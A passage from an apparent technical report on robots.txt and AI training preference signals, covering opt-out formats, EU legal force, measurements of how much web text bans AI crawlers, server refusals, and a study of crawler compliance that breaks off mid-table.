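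To block training crawlers they don't know about, site owners usually forbid the whole site in the wildcard group and give a few welcome crawlers their own groups. This works only on crawlers that obey the file, and it also shuts out new search engines, archives and academic projects. An owner who admits only Googlebot and Bing's crawler has banned CCBot, perhaps without knowing that it exists. Anyone who counts bans by searching robots.txt files for "CCBot" will miss that site, and will wrongly count a site that names CCBot only to slow it down.

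## Signals that allow crawling but refuse training

Robots.txt was designed to control whether crawlers may fetch a page, which is a separate question from how the page may be used. The owner of the knitting-machine forum may want search engines to read every thread, because that is how people with jammed carriages find the site, but object to companies training language models on the threads. A training preference signal is a machine-readable statement of whether others may train on a page, independent of whether the owner allows fetching.

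Site owners would not need signals that allow crawling but refuse training if every company used separate crawlers for training and search, as OpenAI does. But Google may use Googlebot's copy of a page for both, so a forum that blocks Googlebot to keep its threads out of Google's training data also cuts itself off from Google Search.

### Google-Extended

Google introduced Google-Extended, its token for uses of a page, in September 2023. 9to5Google's *Google lets sites control whether they are used for Bard* (2023) reported that it applied at first to Bard, Google's chatbot of the time, and to Vertex AI, its service for developers. To refuse, an owner writes:

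```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Googlebot still fetches the pages. According to PPC Land, the rule keeps them out of training for future Gemini models and out of grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI. Grounding means giving a model retrieved text to use while it answers a question. PPC Land also reports that the rule does not affect whether a site appears in Google Search or how high it ranks. Site owners can opt out of the AI answers inside Google Search separately, in Google's Search Console.

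No Hacks points out that Google-Extended makes no requests, so it never appears in a server's log. A site owner can see from the log whether GPTBot obeys a ban, but has no similar way to check that Google has complied. Apple's Applebot-Extended works the same way.

### Content Signals and Content-Usage

Google-Extended is addressed to one company. Cloudflare proposed a more general format, Content Signals, in September 2025:

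```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

A third signal, ai-input, covers uses such as grounding. *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), a version submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, has an expiry date of 4 April 2026. Lumar, which checks how ready websites are for AI agents, classes Content Signals as a "platform default", so some of these lines may reflect a provider's settings more than a site owner's decision.

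The IETF's AI Preferences working group has been developing its own format for nearly two years. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a Content-Usage line for robots.txt and a header of the same name that a server can send with a page. If the forum had a folder of press material, its owner could write:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
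Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

The header version would be `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. It suits owners who want to mark a single page or who can't edit robots.txt.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI training as using something "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model", which leaves out models used only for classifying or ranking. Its other two categories are search and AI use. AI use means input to a generative model that the user didn't supply directly. Each preference is y or n, and any other value counts as unknown, so a site owner who copied Cloudflare's "no" into a Content-Usage line would express no preference. If statements conflict, the most restrictive applies, which is the reverse of the rule for Allow and Disallow.

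The working group hasn't reached consensus on these definitions, and Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* found no deployment beyond demonstrations as of 22 August 2026. As with other robots.txt rules, a site owner who gives CCBot its own group must repeat the Content-Usage lines there, which is easy to miss.

### The shared group of 30 October 2026

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that they would support a different format. Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, had proposed it in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and he told the working group's mailing list the same day that Anthropic had begun to implement it. The owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but names a use in place of a crawler:

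```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Disallow expresses a preference against training on the matching pages, and Allow expresses a preference for it. If several paths match, the longest one decides, as usual. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, explains that the group's name starts with a double underscore because some parsers match names loosely, and the prefix makes a crawler unlikely to mistake the group for its own.

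Kelley's format needs no new kind of line. Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's parser discards lines it doesn't recognise, including Content-Usage lines. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, considers avoiding a new kind of line the proposal's chief advantage, because many existing crawlers could read the format sooner.

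A wildcard group never matches the new name, so a forum owner whose robots.txt bans every crawler from the whole site has still expressed no preference about training through this mechanism. This matters when a company buys the forum's threads from a scraper that ignored the ban. An owner whose file has no group for the new name has also expressed no preference, and no file published before the draft had one. A ban on one company's token doesn't apply to other companies, so OpenAI won't treat a rule against Google-Extended as a refusal.

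A training crawler can obey a no-training signal and still request every page, because the signal restricts how pages are used, not whether they are fetched. News coverage blurred this distinction. Moon (2026), in *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*, described a signal that blocks scraping for AI training.

If a site uses the shared refusal to opt out of training and its robots.txt doesn't mention Google-Extended, Google plans to treat Google-Extended as disallowed, which would also remove the site from Gemini's grounded answers. Kessler suggests explicitly allowing Google-Extended to stay in those answers. But according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, Google will apply the shared refusal only if the file doesn't specify Google-Extended. That token governs both training and grounding, so the explicit Allow would apparently permit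 Gemini training too, and a site can't yet refuse training at Google while staying in its grounded answers.

Microsoft is separating training from grounding. It will read the shared group for training and has created a page-level preference for grounding, which will default to "allow". One setting lets Microsoft use a page for grounding in its own products, such as Copilot, but not in the grounding service it sells to other businesses.

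Microsoft has read the NoArchive and NoCache tags as AI controls since 2023, but it will stop on 1 March 2027, so site owners who rely on them to opt out have to act. A site can lose that protection earlier, because Microsoft will ignore the old tags across the whole site as soon as it detects either new preference there. Converting one page as a test would therefore leave all the others unprotected. From 15 December 2026, owners of sites that still use the tags can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools. Deleting the NoArchive tag afterwards would remove a signal that Amazon still treats as a refusal of training.

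### Who honours it

No company has announced that its support is fully in place. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, collected the companies' statements:

| Company | Start of support |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months", as of 30 October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Work has started; no completion date |
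| Meta | No commitment |

*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) is the source for Meta's position. Accounts of Anthropic's position differ. *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026) cites a report in The Verge that Anthropic had already adopted the signal. Kelley's own message was more cautious, and Abu-Fadel described a rollout still under way on 10 November. For now, site owners need to keep their rules for individual crawlers.

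### A file that permits search and refuses training

Suppose the forum's owner wants to appear in search engines, keep the threads out of training data and let anyone train on the press folder. This file makes all three requests:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
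Allow: /press/
```

The results for a repair thread and a press release are:

| Crawler or use | /threads/repair/jammed-carriage | /press/open-day |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot, for Search | Fetch | Fetch |
| Gemini training and grounding | Refused | Allowed |
| Bing's crawler | Fetch; training refused from February 2027 | Fetch; training allowed |
| OAI-SearchBot | Fetch | Fetch |
| GPTBot and ClaudeBot | Don't fetch | Fetch |
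| CCBot | Fetch; preference against training | Fetch; preference for training |

Once OpenAI and Anthropic honour the shared group, the owner could remove GPTBot and ClaudeBot from the last group. Both crawlers would then download the threads, and the companies would have to exclude those threads from training afterwards. Keeping the names prevents the downloads and avoids the question of which rule applies if the shared group and a GPTBot rule disagree. Sasson found no answer to that question in OpenAI's documentation.

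### What it means for Common Crawl

CCBot fetches pages, but Common Crawl doesn't train models on them, so the shared group doesn't restrict the crawler. Under the file above, CCBot would archive every thread. This could suit an owner who has banned CCBot only to prevent training, because linguists could study the threads again. The preference can prevent training only if the people who train on the archive look it up.

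Corpus builders who use Common Crawl can check pages for these signals, with some effort. Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files that CCBot collects, so a builder can match a page to the file that applied when CCBot fetched it. A Content-Usage header is easier to find because the WARC file stores it with the page. The plain-text WET files contain neither the robots.txt files nor the headers.

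Refusals are harder to apply to old captures. Illyes and Thomson tie a preference to the copy of robots.txt that is current when the crawler fetches the page, and a later change takes effect only after the crawler has fetched both the file and the page again. Under that rule, if the forum adds its refusal in January 2027, the refusal doesn't apply to any earlier capture. For threads that no longer change, CCBot might not pick up the refusal for years.

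Deduplication could accidentally remove a refusal of training. Suppose a builder has two identical captures of a thread, one from before the refusal and one from after. If the builder deletes the later copy as a duplicate, the remaining copy has no preference attached. Keller and Thomson's rule that the most restrictive statement applies would help only if the builder treated the two captures as one text and collected the preferences for both.

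Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, raises a related objection in Abu-Fadel's article. The companies backing the shared group have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or to stop buying text from outside scrapers. A company could therefore keep a promise about its own crawler and still obtain the same pages from these other sources.

### Legal force

European Union law gives some refusals legal effect. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works published online. If the reservation is valid, a company needs a licence or another exception to copy the work for mining. Rightholders can't opt out of Article 3, which permits research organisations and cultural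 heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations. This requirement has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Providers can use a separate, voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. Signatories commit to following machine-readable preferences, and Cooper reports that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed. Providers that haven't signed must still meet the Act's requirement.

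A line in a robots.txt file isn't necessarily a valid reservation. The directive doesn't list accepted formats, and the shared group is defined in an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. But a company that has publicly promised to read the group would struggle to argue that it couldn't identify the refusal. The directive also gives the choice to the rightholder, who for a forum post is usually the member who wrote it. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server. The forum's owner may therefore need authority under the site's terms before a refusal counts as a reservation for members' posts.

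Kelley's rule about silence also has limited legal effect, because it covers only what a file expresses through his mechanism. A European court could still find a reservation of rights in a site's ban on individual crawlers or in its terms.

American copyright law has no equivalent opt-out. Courts decide whether training is fair use, and ignoring a preference signal is not in itself an infringement. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a binding requirement on Google under competition rules. According to ConfigDeck's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, Google must let publishers withhold content from AI search features and model training without a ranking penalty. The requirement applies only to Google.

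### Objections from site owners and developers

Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' standards coalition SPUR, objects that the shared group allows training unless a site's owner opts out. Formally, a missing group means the preference is unknown, and Keller and Thomson take no position on how a company should treat one. In practice, the company decides, and one that wants training data has a strong incentive to use the site. Springer's objection therefore accurately describes what will happen to sites whose owners do nothing.

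He also criticises the companies for backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. Cooper agrees that the draft has no official standing but thinks its backers could make it the usual format anyway. The companies had made no comparable commitments to the working group's more developed drafts, so this draft gives owners something they can use sooner, but with less say in its design.

Many publishers object to more than training. Cloudflare estimated that in June 2025 Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. The estimate may miss some visits from apps. The shared group wouldn't reduce that crawling, and it doesn't cover AI answers that draw on a page without training on it. Cooper finds it notable that there is no search preference, since Google and Microsoft run almost the entire search market and could have offered owners a simple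 way to accept search and refuse training. Microsoft's grounding preference fills part of the gap for its own products. The working group is still arguing over a wider category for AI use.

Developers worry about overly broad preferences because search engines train models to rank pages, so a refusal of all training could make a page hard to list properly. Keller and Thomson address this by letting permission for search cover any training whose results are used only for search. A search engine may therefore still train a ranking model on a page whose owner refuses AI training but allows search. Companies that sell web data will need to record whether they fetched each page for a live answer, an index or a training corpus, and Kessler expects their customers to press them on this.

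Site owners can't easily check compliance with any of these formats. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) lists verifiability among the properties that matter for such signals. Owners can see in their server logs whether a banned crawler came back, but not whether a company trained on a page its crawler was allowed to fetch.

According to Abu-Fadel's article, the firm ScalePost counted roughly a billion requests in 30 days from the four companies' crawlers to more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% were for robots.txt, but that is about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 per property per day. A crawler that keeps its copy for 24 hours needs only one such request a day for each host, so the low share mainly reflects how many pages the crawlers fetch between checks rather than how rarely they check the file.

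## How much text the exclusion rules cover

Published estimates of how much of the web bans AI crawlers range from about 2% to about 45%. They differ in large part because some researchers count sites, others count the text on those sites, and others look only at the largest or most visited sites.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million tokens from 100 sites. Ten large sites supply 5.5 million tokens each, and ninety small ones supply 0.5 million each. Three of the large sites ban both GPTBot and CCBot, a fourth bans only GPTBot, and a fifth bans only CCBot. Two of the small sites ban both crawlers.

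| Rule | Share of sites | Share of tokens | Share of the ten largest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans GPTBot | 6% | 23% | 40% |
| Bans CCBot | 6% | 23% | 40% |
| Bans at least one of them | 7% | 28.5% | 50% |

Large sites ban crawlers more often, so the share of all sites that ban them understates the loss of text, while the share of the ten largest sites overstates it. Someone building a corpus from Common Crawl would lose 23% of the text, and so would OpenAI. Neither crawler loses the 28.5% shown in the bottom row.

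### The 2024 baseline

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of this kind in *Consent in Crisis*. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, 3,950 different domains in total, and added 10,000 random domains that appear in all three corpora. For these roughly 14,000 domains, they collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages.

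The main measure is restricted tokens, the share of a corpus's tokens that come from domains whose robots.txt fully bans at least one AI organisation's crawler. The organisations are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. All of a domain's tokens count as restricted even if it bans only Cohere's crawler. Partial bans are excluded, even when a domain closes every directory but one.

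| Tokens | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpora | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest domains | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest domains | 3% | Nearly 45% |

The figures estimate how many of the tokens still in the corpora, such as those in C4's text from April 2019, came from domains whose rules had since barred at least one AI crawler.

As in the invented corpus, full bans on the real web were more common among larger domains. Of the randomly sampled domains, 3.4% had a full ban, compared with 26.5% of the 2,000 largest and 38.4% of the 100 largest. The estimates for whole corpora are less certain than those for large domains because they rely on the random sample. The estimate for RefinedWeb is 6.6%, plus or minus 2.3 percentage points.

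Among C4's largest domains, more than 28% of tokens were restricted for at least one crawler. Bans on OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% each for Common Crawl's CCBot and Anthropic's crawler, 9.8% for Google's robots.txt token for AI and 4.1% for Meta's crawler. About half of the restricted text was therefore still open to CCBot, so the 28% figure is about twice Common Crawl's actual loss.

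The published shares may be somewhat too low. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, estimated that the program used to produce them misread about 10% of robots.txt files. The program missed many bans because it treated User-agent lines as case-sensitive and mishandled groups. Longpre and colleagues have since corrected it.

### How the forecast fared

Longpre and colleagues also forecast the next twelve months with a statistical model that extends a series from its recent values and any repeating pattern. They predicted that by April 2025 the restricted share of tokens would rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points across the corpora and by 7 to 11 points among the largest domains.

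The first prediction looks about right. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed documents from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from FineWeb, if their sites disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025. This reduced the token count by 8%, and the forecast implies a reduction of 7–11% three months later. The comparison is loose because the corpus and the list of crawlers both differ.

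*Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open language model, describes a similar exercise by an overlapping group of researchers. Their English data also lost about 8% of its tokens, but their multilingual data lost only about 4%. Sites in other languages apparently ban AI crawlers less often, so the English figures shouldn't be applied to the whole web.

The prediction for the largest domains has less support. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024 and had a robots.txt file throughout. Bans surged after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023 and then rose slowly. By the end, 12–14% of the sites that had always been in the top 5,000 named and fully banned at least one AI crawler, as did 8–10% of the others. The share in the top group had levelled off and even dipped. These are shares of sites, so they don't directly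 contradict the token forecast, but they don't look like the start of another steep rise.

Licensing deals explain part of the dip. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their bans on GPTBot. Many belonged to companies that had announced agreements with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, Stack Exchange and Dotdash Meredith. A model that extends past values can't account for such deals. It also had little useful data, because most of the rise it extended was a single reaction to the arrival of crawler names that site owners could ban. Liu and colleagues found a second, smaller rise after August 2024, around the time the EU's AI Act came into force, though the timing alone doesn't show that the law caused it.

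### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent count covers the million sites that Chrome users visit most, which account for 95% of the browser's page loads. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fetched these sites' robots.txt files in September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully banned GPTBot and 9.5% fully banned CCBot. But 4.0% banned Googlebot too, so some of the bans probably have nothing to do with AI.

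Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% banned GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. The share also varied by topic, from 4.0% for shopping to 9.0% for education and more than 14% for entertainment and for news and politics.

A newer census covers the top 10,000 domains in Tranco, a ranking of popular domains. AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026) first reported that 26.1% of sites banned CCBot and 25.2% banned GPTBot. Four days later, AnswerIndex corrected these figures to 17.8% and 16.8%. It had counted 715 sites that refused its request for robots.txt as banning every crawler, although the robots.txt standard treats a refusal as a missing file.

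The original figure, 26.1% of 7,083 sites, is about 1,849. Subtracting the 715 refusals leaves 1,134, which is 17.8% of the 6,368 sites whose files AnswerIndex could read. Because the mistake added the same 715 sites to every crawler's total, it distorted the smallest totals most. The share banning OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, fell from 16.2% to 6.7%, so the original figures obscured much of the difference between how sites treat training and search crawlers.

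The percentage still depends on the denominator after the correction. The 1,134 domains that ban CCBot are about 11% of all 10,000. Some of the 715 refusing sites may also keep CCBot out, but through a server refusal rather than a rule.

News publishers ban crawlers far more often. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, covers about 500 publishers and finds that 41.3% ban CCBot and 38.1% ban GPTBot. Half ban none of the 63 crawlers that IPTC tracks, and almost a quarter ban more than twenty. IPTC deliberately included publishers that barred its own crawler, since leaving them out would have removed those most likely to object.

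Young software companies are at the other extreme. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of 600 companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and got usable responses from 569 sites on 7 October 2026. Of these, 18 (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler, and 13 blocked CCBot. The researchers disclose that they run a company that sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers. They fixed their rules for classifying blocks before collecting the main sample but didn't file them with a public registry.

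| Sites counted | Date | Ban CCBot | Ban GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million most visited | September 2025 | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Top 10,000 domains, readable files only | November 2026 | 17.8% | 16.8% |
| About 500 news publishers | 2026 | 41.3% | 38.1% |
| 569 start-up sites | October 2026 | 2.3% | 1.9% |

The kind of site explains most of these differences. A start-up publishes largely marketing and documentation, which it wants as many people and machines as possible to read, whereas a newspaper sells its text. How a study defines blocking matters less. Mehri and colleagues counted a site as blocking a crawler if it closed even one of six common paths, such as the blog or the pricing page. This test is looser than requiring a full ban, yet it produced the lowest figures in the table.

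Even among news sites, the share that bans GPTBot depends on which sites are counted. It is a little over 14% in Cloudflare's news and politics category, which also includes government sites, 34.2% among 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and 38.1% among IPTC's publishers. The "nearly 45%" in Longpre and colleagues is a share of tokens from the largest news domains, and it counts a ban on any of the seven organisations.

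The four counts in the table are shares of sites, not of text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had barred CCBot from those pages by August 2025. Fan and colleagues found 8% in the same corpus. The two figures are compatible, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled only pages from the million most visited sites, where bans are more common. They also checked each page's own address, which catches partial bans, and did so seven months later than Fan and colleagues did. The 8% is the better guide to the corpus as a whole, though it is now almost two years old.

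The recent counts also show that CCBot is now banned slightly more often than GPTBot, both by news publishers and by the top 10,000 sites. In the spring of 2024, among C4's largest domains, the sites that banned OpenAI's crawlers held twice as much text as those that banned CCBot. Licensing deals may have contributed to this change, since a publisher that sells its archive to OpenAI has reason to readmit GPTBot but not CCBot, whose copies are free to everyone. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that publishers including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers while banning others.

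Exclusion rules now seem to change slowly. Over six days in November 2026, AnswerIndex found that only 27 of 6,317 sites changed how they treated any of the 14 crawlers it tracks. Fox News and the coding site CodePen both began banning the same eight training crawlers, and two other sites dropped their bans on those eight.

### Which text becomes scarcer

The sites that supply the most training text differ from the rest of the web. Longpre and colleagues found that half of the 2,000 largest domains carried news or periodicals, compared with 5% of a random sample. Almost a quarter of the largest domains had a paywall, compared with under 2% of the random sample. Organisations' and personal websites made up 71% of the random sample but 13% of the largest domains. Bans are concentrated among the large domains, so a crawler that obeys them collects less news and fewer forums and social media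 sites. Company pages, shops and personal blogs make up a larger share of what remains.

The measured shift is in that direction but small. Fan and colleagues sorted the documents in FineWeb-Edu by topic and format before and after removing the sites with bans. News articles and text on science and technology lost some share, personal blogs gained some, and little else changed. Removing 8% of a corpus can't lower any category's share by more than 8 percentage points, but it could remove nearly all of a small category, such as the archives of a few medical publishers.

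Bans affect the age of the text in a corpus as well as its topics. A ban leaves earlier captures in the archive, so a corpus that draws on many years of Common Crawl has plenty of news from 2019 and much less from last month. Longpre and colleagues expected bans to make training data less fresh for this reason.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no fall in educational quality when they scored samples from each FineWeb release with the model Hugging Face had used to select FineWeb-Edu. The share of tokens good enough for that selection rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Valuable text that the model fails to recognise could still have been lost.

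Their best-known finding is that 58.0% of the outlets Media Bias/Fact Check rates as neutral banned GPTBot, against 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The share was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those rated low. Liu and colleagues found that some popular right-wing misinformation sites explicitly allow AI crawlers.

The gap between left and right depends on how political lean is measured. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also rated sites by which registered American voters had shared links to them on Twitter. Of the sites that both parties' voters shared about equally, 18.5% banned GPTBot. The rates for sites with strongly Democratic and strongly Republican audiences were nearly the same, at 7.3% and 7.0%. Sites near the political centre ban GPTBot more often on both measures, but only the outlet ratings show a large difference between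 left and right. The researchers don't report adjusting for an outlet's size or owner, so neutral outlets may ban more often because more of them belong to large publishers with lawyers and subscribers.

It is harder to show that these bans have changed the training data. On the audience scale, strongly partisan sites supplied 27.7% of tokens in FineWeb's 2020 release and 31.0% in 2025. These are presumably shares of the text from rated sites, since most of the web has no political rating. The paper's discussion section gives much larger increases between the years before 2023 and the years after, 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right. It doesn't explain how these fit with the 12% relative rise in its results, so the smaller figure is safer to quote. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that bans caused the rise, and changes in what Common Crawl visits could also have contributed.

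### Why rules are a poor guide to owners' wishes

All these counts treat a ban as an objection and the lack of one as acceptance. Many more owners seem to object in their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues had a language model classify the terms and estimated that about 45% of C4's tokens, plus or minus 15 points, came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, compared with 5% for robots.txt. But many of these clauses are standard legal text against copying that predates chatbots, and terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. The share of tokens whose owners oppose training therefore probably lies between 5% and 45%.

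A site's robots.txt file and its terms of service often contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues classified 35.1% of the tokens in C4's largest domains as coming from sites with terms against crawling but no robots.txt file. Their timeline shows that almost every large domain had a robots.txt file by 2024, so this group probably includes sites whose files restrict nothing. Other site owners tried to object but named the wrong crawler. On 4.5% of sites, robots.txt banned "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, but allowed ClaudeBot.

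In the start-up sample, 98 robots.txt files had a group for GPTBot but only 11 sites blocked it, so counting every file that names GPTBot would have overstated the number of bans about ninefold. Sites that do block it may be taking an opening position in a negotiation, as the publishers that lifted their bans after signing with OpenAI evidently were.

Many people who put work online have no control over their site's robots.txt file. Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 websites of professional artists and found that more than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists using it had done so. Carbonmade banned GPTBot and CCBot on every customer's site by default. ArtStation, which hosted about a fifth of the sites, banned neither and offered no way to change that. A count of robots.txt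 files therefore doesn't measure how many artists on these two services object to the crawlers, because the hosts made the choice for them.

Squarespace offered a single switch that adds bans on ten AI crawlers, but only 17% of its artists had turned it on. The switch didn't mention robots.txt or list the crawlers it covered, and some of the other 83% may never have noticed it. In a separate survey of 203 artists by the same researchers, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of those said they would probably use it. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks and drew many people already worried about AI, so interest among artists generally may be lower.

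## Server refusals, disobeyed rules and copies already taken

Counts of robots.txt bans miss three ways that a site owner's rules can fail to have the intended result. The knitting forum's server can block a crawler that robots.txt allows, and a crawler can fetch pages that the file forbids. Even if every crawler obeys a ban, copies made before it remain.

### How a server turns a crawler away

A server that refuses a crawler usually returns error code 403 or 429 (too many requests). The 429 code is meant for rate limits, which let a visitor return later at a slower pace. Some bot defences send 503, the code for a server that is temporarily unavailable.

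A challenge page requires visitors to solve a puzzle or their browser to run a script. Most people get through in seconds, but CCBot can do neither, so the challenge blocks it.

Some challenge pages arrive with status code 200, which means success. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) classifies 159 of 4,560 replies with that code, or 3.5%, as challenge pages. A crawler that relies on the code will store text about cookies and human verification as if it were the article, and the corpus builder then has to recognise and delete it.

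Researchers who rely on status codes therefore miss some blocks. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) counts a page as denied only if the server answers with 403 or 429. It also measures how much more often a site denies its inner pages than its front page. A forum that sends its front page but refuses two of five inner pages would score 0.4, while a test of the front page alone would record it as open.

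### Refusals in Common Crawl's archive

In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) searched Common Crawl's snapshot of November and December 2023 for sites that refused CCBot even though their robots.txt files didn't disallow it. They extracted the text of stored replies with a status code other than 200 and wrote 147 patterns that match the wording of refusals. They labelled each pattern with the type of refusal, the reason given and the provider. One pattern matches a sentence on Cloudflare's block page about a security service that protects the site from online attacks.

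About 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of those in the snapshot, explicitly refused the crawler, using 31 different status codes. Two of the most common were 406, which officially means that the server can't supply the requested format, and 430, an unofficial code that the shop platform Shopify sends.

The codes also did not reliably indicate how long a refusal would last. Around 80% of the refusing sites refused every request. Among the sites that used 429, supposedly a temporary limit, 40% never let CCBot in. Refusals with 430 ended soonest, and those with 403 lasted longer. Ansar and colleagues suggest that a crawler should give up after a 406, wait a long time after a 403 and wait less after a 430.

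Refusals are hard to tell from faults. A 403 can come from a bot defence or from an owner who set a folder's permissions wrongly, and a 503 can come from a defence or an overloaded machine. The patterns help only if the page gives a reason for the error, so they miss servers that send only a code or drop the connection. The researchers also didn't search replies with code 200, which some challenge pages use. The true share of refusing sites was therefore probably above 1.68%.

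Most of the refusals found came from one company's settings. ModSecurity, a firewall program, accounted for 70% of the refusing domains, and 92% of those were on servers of Newfold Digital, a group of web hosting companies whose rule blocks CCBot. These Newfold domains made up 64% of all refusing domains, or more than half a million. Without them, the share of domains refusing CCBot would have been about 0.6%. The owners' robots.txt files had not disallowed the crawler.

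Popular sites refuse automated visitors more often. Earlier research that *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* cites found that 7–15% of the 10,000 most popular sites returned a 403, 429 or 503, depending on how the researchers configured the browser. AnswerIndex's census recorded refusals from 10% of sites, which is within that range. Mehri and colleagues got a refusal code from only 7 of their 600 start-up sites. None of these researchers used CCBot, and a site's defences may block a known crawler more or less often than an unfamiliar one.

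### Default blocking and allowlists

The 2023 snapshot predates Cloudflare's main measures against AI crawlers, which are a blocking feature introduced in mid-2024 and a later default block on new domains. Ansar and colleagues point out that Cloudflare classes CCBot as an AI bot, although many people who use Common Crawl's archive have nothing to do with AI. If the owner of the knitting forum moved to a new domain behind Cloudflare and kept the default settings, the server would probably start refusing CCBot even though robots.txt still allowed it.

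In July 2025 Cloudflare also began testing a service that lets site owners charge crawlers. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, an owner can give each crawler free access, charge it a domain-wide price, or block it. The crawlers covered include CCBot, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives its archive away, is less able to pay than the companies that train on that archive, so a price may keep CCBot out of sites that still admit GPTBot.

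Cloudflare can also write rules into a customer's robots.txt, between markers that identify the section as its own. Mehri and colleagues treat a ban in that section as a platform default. They class a ban as probably accidental if it blocks a search crawler while a content signal in the same file permits search. A researcher can find such contradictions by reading the file, but it doesn't show blocks made at the network level.

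Some publishers now refuse every AI crawler they haven't approved. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time had both adopted such allowlists by June 2026. If the server enforces the list, the publisher doesn't have to rely on crawlers obeying it.

### Whether crawlers obey the file

To test how crawlers respond to stricter rules, Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt of one busy university website every two weeks in early 2025 (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). The original file allowed almost everything. The researchers first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then limited most of them to a single directory, and finally disallowed the whole site. Eight crawlers, mostly those of search engines, were exempt from the last two versions.

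A crawler's score for the delay version is the share of gaps between its requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Its score for the other two versions is the share of its requests that went to permitted addresses. Under the full ban, a score of 1 means the crawler requested only robots.txt.

| Crawler | 30-second delay | One directory only | Whole site forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
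| ClaudeBot | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPTBot | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Applebot | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

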